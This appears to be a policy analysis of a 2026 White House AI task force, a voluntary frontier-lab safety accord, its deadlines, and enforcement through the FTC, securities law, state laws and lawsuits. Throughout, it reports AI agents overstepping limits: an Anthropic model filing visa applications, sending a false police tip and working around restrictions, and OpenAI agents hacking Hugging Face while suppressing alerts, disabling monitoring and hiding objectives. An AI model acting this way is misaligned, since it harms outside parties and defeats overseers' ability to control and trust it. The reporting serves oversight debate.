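Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as members.

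All four leaders already run or help run large organizations. None of them works at the Commerce Department, which manages the government's voluntary reviews of new AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put their top models through those reviews, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

The members also disagree. Curi reports that Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, have worked privately for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow the companies or reduce competition among them. Kupor did not deny the differences ("we live in D.C.") but said everyone agreed with the president on the need to win.

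Clayton set out the group's purpose in an interview with The Wall Street Journal the day before the announcement. The group would assess the risks and opportunities of AI while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It would also determine what the federal government is responsible for, as Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes the Journal. Clayton had ruled out some conclusions before the group first met. The group can still recommend regulation, but it will probably need stronger evidence to do so because it is starting from the danger of too much.

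Kupor defended the same position to Curi, arguing that lawmakers who assume "a static set of knowledge" would write rules with unintended consequences. His argument has some force against fixed technical limits, but less against a duty to report accidents, which does not depend on how the models work. He also suggested that different agencies might end up regulating AI in their own fields, but said it was too early to know.

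### The 120 days

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force's report on risks, opportunities and the government's responsibility is due at the end of that period, which is 12 February 2027 counting from the meeting. Kupor has said that the report will not be a "Ph.D. dissertation".

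The members are supposed to hear from people outside the industry before writing it. Trump named consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators, as well as the AI companies. Kupor planned to start with energy, manufacturing, security and financial services.

The meeting on 15 October produced assignments but no rules. According to a White House account that Bloomberg obtained and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relayed, the members did not discuss any new laws or regulations. They divided the work as follows:

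- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord itself.
- Michael builds a system through which AI companies report incidents. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, writes a separate report on AI risk.

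The advisers' report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest to the accord. If the advisers take it seriously, they will have to ask how good a company's controls should be, which the signatories left open. Their answer would be most useful before 12 February, while the task force can still draw on it.

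### The model that applied for visas

The task force had its first case a week before that meeting. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites an official who said the model had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems.

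In another case, Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the company's agents had also tried to access a range of government websites. Late on 9 October Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which did not identify the systems affected. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

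These incidents were much milder than the attack on Hugging Face, but they were harder to catch in one respect, because an agent filling in a public form looks like any other visitor, while security software can spot one probing a server. The accord's clause about access "in unintended ways" seems to cover the visa applications, since nobody at Anthropic wanted its model to apply for a visa. However, a company that monitored only for hacking would have missed them.

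Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about four months after the first visa application, and told the State Department within about two weeks. The Philadelphia tip dated from July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened, so better monitoring could have saved months, compared with the days that a duty to report incidents at once would have saved.

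### "Not optional"

The task force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement to the whole industry. They wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the bodies affected, and to help any Americans it had harmed. They added that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated".

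Curi and colleagues described this as a mandate and a break with an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name". They noted that the leaders had not explained how they would enforce it or what the penalty would be. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

It is unclear what makes the word "must" binding. The leaders referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier companies, presumably the accord, but the accord has no clause about reporting incidents to the government. The warning also covers every AI company, including the many that never signed. The statement is a press release from a group without statutory authority.

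Individual members have legal powers. Ferguson's commission, for example, was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer protection law. Those powers predate 9 October, and the statement did not add to them. A company that ignored the statement would face no greater risk in court than before, but it would antagonize officials who can open an investigation.

The leaders also did not say what counts as an incident. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day will see many small mistakes, such as a wrong button pressed on a customer's website. Michael's staff could not read reports of every such mistake from all six signatories, but if each company reported only what it considered serious, the companies would decide what the government learned. A workable system needs a threshold, such as any unauthorized access to an outside computer or any false statement to a public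 authority, along with a deadline in hours and one address to report to.

It also needs to give companies a reason to come forward. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots therefore report mistakes that nobody else would have discovered. In its first case, by contrast, the task force publicly rebuked a company that had reported itself. The rebuke was understandable, since the Philadelphia police had a right to know sooner. But another company that finds that its model has sent a stray form to an agency may conclude that it is safer to say nothing, particularly when one of the officials who would receive its report also chairs the commission investigating its rivals.

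The usual solution is to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, but the task force has no power to punish either.

### The December commitments

On Thursday 3 December, representatives of the six signatories met Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which the White House published in a statement that evening. The table follows the list that Stan compiled from the statement.

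| Deadline | Commitment | Wording | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Firm date | Only what the company chooses to announce |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Firm date | Only what the company chooses to announce |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Firm date | The roadmap |
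| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Firm date | Only what the company chooses to announce |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Aim | Only what the company chooses to announce |

All five commitments are voluntary, but some are worded more firmly than others. The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They only "will aim to" hold the board committee meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company whose committee first meets in April would miss the target but not break a promise. The wording may be softer because some boards still have to create the committee and find independent directors for it. It is still unfortunate, because the committee is supposed to review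 the company's compliance with the other commitments.

There is no deadline for introducing the controls. By the end of December, a company has to announce how and when it will introduce them, and by the end of January it needs minimum standards for them. It could meet both deadlines without turning on any new monitors. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, in which case there could be six different minimums.

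In September the signatories wrote that the controls should keep models from accessing systems in "unintended ways", and in its December statement the White House wrote "unexpected ways". The change may be careless drafting, but read literally, the new wording is worse because it leaves out behavior that a company expects but does not intend. After the summer of 2026, a company running a cybersecurity test might well expect its agents to try to break out, and it should still stop them.

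Hiring an auditor within four weeks, over Christmas, will be easy for some signatories and hard for others. Anthropic had already announced in October that it was working with METR and Accenture. A company that has not yet started looking may sign whatever contract it can get by New Year's Eve, however narrow its scope. This is more likely because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the one for the standards. It would be sensible to leave the contract's scope open until February, and perhaps to ask the auditor to comment on the draft standards, which would be a benefit of hiring the auditor first.

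Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no deadline for repairing the faults they find, no date for the board committee's second meeting, and no commitment to publish a report. An auditor hired on 31 December could still be collecting documents nearly a year later without putting the company in breach.

No deadline had passed by early December, so it was too soon to judge compliance. Anthropic had already revised how it evaluates models in response to the October cases of the visa applications and the false tip, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The task force had demanded safeguards of this kind, but it probably deserves little of the credit, because Anthropic had found the problem itself in September and announced the suspension of internet access on the same day as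 the warning.

### Pressure without a penalty

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The dates matter because a company with no auditor on 1 January will have to admit that it missed the deadline, possibly in front of five competitors that met it.

Publicity and attention from senior officials have worked elsewhere without any penalty. In 2011 a British government review led by Mervyn Davies, a banker and former minister, asked the country's 100 largest listed companies to fill a quarter of their board seats with women by 2015. Ministers wrote to the companies that lagged, the review published progress reports, and newspapers named the boards that were still all male. Women's share of board seats rose from 12.5 percent to 26.1 percent in under five years,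 though no law required it.

That campaign depended on a number that anyone could check, because companies have to publish the names of their directors. Some of the accord's commitments are also easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, and a list of six names is easy to publicize. So the signatories will probably meet most of the deadlines, at least formally. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge the quality of an audit.

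Kupor and other officials rely on a different source of pressure, securities law. Curi reported that they believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have severe consequences under that law, which rival traditional government oversight. A company that knows about a serious flaw and misleads its investors about it can be in legal trouble. But securities law protects investors, and a company can avoid much of the risk by saying very little in public about its audits.

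Officials can also cause problems for a company in ways unrelated to the accord. In a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies could "disproportionately or selectively" target it, for example through investigations, licensing restrictions or visa actions against its employees. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that the government approved 219 of the company's workers for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign staff, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

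The filing is weak evidence that such pressure exists, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The pressure it describes is also the wrong kind, because Anthropic expected to become a target for its public statements on AI regulation and safety and did not mention poor audits or missed deadlines. If officials punish companies for their opinions, the easiest way for a company to stay safe is to keep quiet about the risks of AI, which it could do without having any monitors.

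Another use of regular meetings is to share information. On 3 December the officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Such exchanges need no penalty to enforce them, because both sides want to know what the other has found.

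The task force could easily get more out of the deadlines. Clayton and Cairncross's working group could ask each signatory for the name of its auditor, the models and controls the audit covers, and the date it will end, then publish the answers in January. The answers would not reveal any trade secrets. A company that refused would stand out, as companies with all-male boards did in Britain.

Following up after 12 February is the harder problem. Curi describes a group that works for 120 days. If its members return to their other jobs after reporting, nobody may be left to follow up on the deadlines, the last of which is 31 January.

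That leaves the task force less than two weeks to find out who met it and account for that in its report. An audit that begins in January will probably still be under way when the report is due.

A permanent body could then take over. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government and others to take part. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Without such a body, it is unclear who in the government would ask to see the first audits.

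## Enforcement under existing law and proposed bills

A court might ask to see the audits even if no official does. No federal law requires an AI company to hire an auditor or form a board committee, so a signatory that does neither breaks no rule written for AI. But it has made a public promise, and American law has several ways to punish a company whose actions contradict its public statements.

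### Why the accord is probably not a contract

Courts generally enforce a promise as a contract if the parties meant to bind themselves, agreed on reasonably definite terms and exchanged something of value. Intent to be bound would be hard to show for the accord, because on the day of the signing Trump called it "morally binding" and Speaker Johnson called it a "statement of principles".

The terms are also too vague. A judge who ordered a company to have "robust" controls would first have to decide what counts as robust. The December commitments are clearer, and so easier to enforce, since "hire an external auditor by 31 December" specifies an action and a date, but the White House presented them as voluntary.

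The government promised nothing in return for the companies' promises. The six companies arguably exchanged promises with each other, which can be enough to form a contract. However, a company that sued a rival for having no auditor would have to show what it had lost as a result, and the rival's lawyers would then ask to inspect the plaintiff's own controls.

Customers probably could not enforce the accord either. Outsiders can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right, and the accord's general references to customers and the public probably do not show that intent. Even without a contract, courts sometimes protect people who reasonably relied on a promise, but they usually require a clear promise and a loss caused by relying on it.

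The administration could make the accord binding without Congress by writing the four layers into the contracts under which agencies buy AI. A company that lied about its audits to get paid could then owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. Large private customers could also demand the four layers in their contracts.

### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning it would probably affect their decisions about the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

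The FTC has used this law to enforce voluntary promises before. Between 2000 and 2015, American companies could bring personal data from Europe by declaring that they followed a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbor. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members, often because their certification had lapsed, which is easy to prove. It brought far fewer cases about whether members followed the principles.

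The accord would probably lead to the same pattern. If a signatory announced that an outside auditor was checking all its frontier models, but the contract covered only one, the FTC could prove the claim false with the announcement and the contract. It would have much more trouble with a company that says it is "committed to" strong controls and has weak ones, because the accord sets no standard for the controls. Anthropic, for example, has a web page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and a claim to be working towards a commitment is hard to disprove.

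Materiality is another difficulty. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts may care a great deal about audits, but someone who uses a free chatbot for recipes may never have heard of the accord.

The FTC could instead argue that a practice is unfair. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An unfairness claim fits break-ins better than a deception claim does, because the people whose data an agent takes may never have dealt with the company that trained it.

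The FTC usually responds to a first offense with an order, often lasting 20 years, rather than a fine. Breaking the order can then cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC's privacy settlement with Facebook required an outside assessor and a board committee, much like two of the accord's layers, and the company could not quietly drop them.

### The FTC's investigation and its chairman

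The FTC is already investigating two signatories. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) broke the news of its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 15 October. Each is 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies.

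The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its incident records show. The investigation predates the December deadlines, so the commission can proceed even if no company has broken a promise made in the accord. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

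Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he knows exactly what the companies agreed to. But the two roles can conflict. If task force officials tell a company in a meeting that its auditor is good enough, the company will cite that assurance when the FTC later calls its claims misleading. Ferguson may also be reluctant to announce that an accord he helps run has failed.

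The FTC has little internal opposition to correct for this, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Anthropic had warned investors that officials might single it out, and Curi saw the FTC's focus on the company as apparent confirmation. The evidence that Anthropic was singled out is limited, because OpenAI also received a subpoena and both companies had serious incidents to explain.

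### Misleading investors

Scott Kupor and other officials on the task force have more confidence in securities law. It applies widely because five of the six signatories now have public shareholders. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

In an ordinary fraud suit, investors must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it when they traded, and that they lost money because of it. Suing is easier for people who bought shares in Anthropic's offering if the registration documents were misleading, because they do not have to prove that the company knew.

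Anthropic protected itself by warning investors about risks, which took up 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

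Mowshowitz thought the filing still downplayed the danger "quite a lot". Even so, it mentions the possibility of a disaster, so investors who lose money after one will find it hard to claim that the risk wasn't disclosed.

Warnings to investors about a risk protect a company less when the event has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed user data on its Google+ social network, and Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the investors' suit proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A signatory would run a similar risk if it told investors that an auditor "may" find weaknesses in its controls after the auditor had already found them.

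Broad promises of good conduct rarely support such a suit. Hewlett-Packard's investors sued after its chief executive, who had publicly championed the company's ethics code, resigned in 2010 for violating it. The same appeals court dismissed the suit in 2017 because it considered the code a set of aspirations rather than a statement of fact. Most of the accord reads like an ethics code, so investors who sued over a broken promise in it would probably lose too.

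### What counts as reasonable care

People harmed by an AI company could sue it for negligence even if they never bought its products or shares. They would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury.

The accord is most useful for proving carelessness, because courts often look at what others in an industry do. If six leading developers have an outside auditor, a developer without one looks careless, even if, like Microsoft or Amazon, it never signed. A signatory with all four layers could cite them in its defense, which would help but not settle the case. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tugs had none. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry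 can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find all six signatories careless if they all bought superficial audits.

Causation would be harder to prove. The plaintiff must persuade a jury that a proper audit would have found the fault and that the company would have fixed it in time. In June, OpenAI staff knew about the agents' behavior and let the test continue, so a defendant could argue that another report would have changed nothing.

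Another problem is that negligence law often does not compensate people who lost only money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's supreme court ruled that local businesses could not recover lost income from the gas company unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. A company that shuts down its servers for a week after an AI agent breaks in might face the same objection if it sued for lost income.

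The accord would not help plaintiffs much in suits over the July break-in. OpenAI signed it two months later, and courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, since that would discourage companies from making such improvements.

Audit reports can also become evidence. After a data breach, Capital One hired a security firm to investigate, and in 2020 a judge ordered the bank to give the firm's report to customers who were suing it. The ruling gave companies a reason to hire investigators through their lawyers and to keep written findings short. AI companies may treat their auditors the same way, which would make the reports to the board committee less candid.

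### The suits against OpenAI

California is trying the broadest approach. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July break-in, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He relied on the state's long-standing Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights a community shares.

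The fraudulent-practices claim resembles an FTC deception case. Bonta contends that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court accepts those figures, they are strong evidence that the public had an incomplete picture. The state would still have to show that the omission was likely to mislead people, and OpenAI may dispute what counts as losing control.

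The nuisance claim is less certain. The agents entered one private company's servers, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. California therefore has to base its claim on the danger to the wider public, including critical infrastructure. However, the state can ask for an order to remove the danger without proving that any particular resident was hurt.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million, calculated this way, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

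OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). His point about the reports deserves some sympathy, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If OpenAI had published nothing, Bonta would have had less to quote, but the company would have been more exposed to a claim of concealment.

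A class action against OpenAI in San Francisco tests whether a developer is responsible for hacking by its agents. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it under a California law against unauthorized access to computers, Duball reports. They argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Another California law, AB 316, supports them because it bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But the hacking law generally applies to people who enter a system knowingly, and the plaintiffs may find it hard to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the hacking in time. Anthropic warned in a September version of its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" because it is unclear which laws apply.

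On 1 June, before the break-in, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally over the dangers of ChatGPT, asking for an injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Boone counted at least eight states that had sued over the chatbot's effects on users. These cases concern advice to individuals rather than agents that hack, but they could produce the first rulings on what care an AI developer owes the public.

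### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House lunch. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadlines.

| | The accord | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
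|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The six signatories | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Mainly large developers, also with a $500 million revenue threshold |
| Main duties | Four layers of checks | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
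| Outside audit | Yes | Not required, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | None in the text | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | State attorney general | State attorney general |

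The accord calls for more checking than either state's law, but less disclosure. The accord and state law can reinforce each other, because SB 53 lets California penalize a large developer that does not follow its own published framework. If a signatory wrote the outside audit and the board committee into its framework, it could be fined up to $1 million per violation for skipping them. A company could do this at once to show it was serious about the accord, though its lawyers would probably advise against it because of the exposure to fines.

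A $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity and a court order would matter more.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the incident counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. This may be partly why California turned to its older and broader laws.

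### Attempts to override the states

All six signatories of the accord still have to obey SB 53, a state law. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, but the accord is a promise by companies and does not have that effect.

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that each law it challenges conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

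In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the day of the signing and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. Congress had not overridden the state laws when California sued in November.

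The terms of a national rule matter more than whether there is one. A single rule would spare companies from following 50 different ones, and a strong one could protect people in states that have none. But if Congress overrode the states and wrote only the accord's four layers into law, Californians would lose the published frameworks and incident reports, and the audits required instead might not be made public.

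### Bills to make checks compulsory

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill to create an AI Safety Board. The bill would require developers to provide access to a new model 45 days before its release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, which a single objection can prevent, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The defeat therefore does not show how many senators opposed the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing for it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

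The 45 days would give government testers time that the accord does not guarantee to anyone, but a deadline tied to release would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the July break-in. The 30-day limit is also generous, since Anthropic reported the visa applications in about half that time and the task force still rebuked it. A deadline for *finding* incidents, such as a duty to search agents' records every month, would have helped more in that case.

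Some Republicans also want compulsory checks. John Kennedy of Louisiana has his own bill. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley of Missouri had joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In 2025 the two had proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing.

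Dario Amodei's plan, published about six weeks after he signed the accord, goes furthest beyond it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

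The waiting period is meant to reduce a danger that the accord does not address. If each model helps build a stronger successor, an unnoticed flaw can carry over into the successor's training before testers have finished with the first model. The wait would give testers two or three months. It would also require a definition of "much stronger" that companies could not evade by releasing many small improvements, and inspectors who could tell what a company's models were doing internally.

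Amodei wants a law because Anthropic will not do most of this alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted the rest to apply to the whole industry. That is consistent with Anthropic's policy on safety thresholds. Without a law, the slowdown Amodei has been asking for since September therefore depends on his competitors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

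David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The term describes an industry that gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors. Compulsory testing has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic's revenue would cover it in under three hours, but a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on audits.

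This is a good argument against applying the rules to everyone, but a much weaker one against a law that covers only the few largest developers. California and New York have already shown how to write such a law by using revenue thresholds. The waiting period would also delay the leading companies most, because their models are strong enough to trigger it. Sacks could reply that companies just below the threshold would be afraid to grow, or that Anthropic's staff would have too much influence on the technical definitions. Congress could address the second problem by having the definitions written by an agency whose employees cannot move directly to jobs at the companies they regulate.

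The charge of capture fits the accord at least as well. Its main author runs one of the six companies it covers, and Sacks praised it. Sacks is concerned about rules that keep competitors out of the market, which a voluntary accord cannot do. But capture can also mean that an industry gets rules too weak to constrain it, and the accord is a fairly good example because it has no penalties.

Congress could also let that agency update the technical thresholds, which would partly answer Kupor's objection that detailed laws assume a fixed state of knowledge.

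### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses when the new Congress meets in January. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concluded that AI had decided few races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favored safety rules did well.

Senators can usually delay a bill until 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. He opposed federal AI legislation when the accord was signed, so a bill needs either support from many Republicans or something he wants.

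Preemption could be the basis for a deal on federal legislation. The administration has spent more than a year trying to stop state AI laws, and Democrats can now refuse to override those laws unless the federal replacement includes real checks. The September draft offered roughly this trade. But both sides have a reason to wait, since Democrats may prefer keeping the California and New York laws to accepting a weak national one, and Trump may prefer to challenge state laws in court. A narrow law, such as a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, has better prospects than Amodei's full plan, particularly since the task force has already told companies that disclosure "is not optional".

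Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, and in January the Democrats will gain the committee chairs, who can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. A congressional committee could demand each signatory's audit contract, the auditor's findings and the minutes of the company's board committee, and publish what it learned. The companies never promised to publish those documents, but they would struggle to withhold them from a determined congressional committee.

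## The case for deregulation and the competition with China

Any bill to make checks compulsory will face the administration's main objection, that binding rules would help China catch up. The accord reflects the same view. It is deregulatory only because it belongs to a federal policy of avoiding new rules, and because the White House welcomed it after weeks of considering an AI regulator. It repealed no rules and did not change the six companies' legal duties.

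### Federal policy from January 2025 to June 2026

Trump began deregulating AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on the technology. The order had required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Few models reached that threshold, but no other federal rule required frontier developers to report such tests.

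The administration's action plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It directed agencies to find rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them. It also addressed some dangers by calling for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for national security risks, but developers could decide whether to cooperate. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centers and to export American AI to allies, both of which appear in the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. He signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025.

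By the spring of 2026, models had become good enough at hacking to worry even people who disliked regulation. David Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". In late May the White House had an order on frontier models ready and had invited AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to Kahn (2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*), tech billionaires persuaded Trump to back off the order even though much of his movement favors AI regulation.

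Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The review starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government select these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get a similar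 model.

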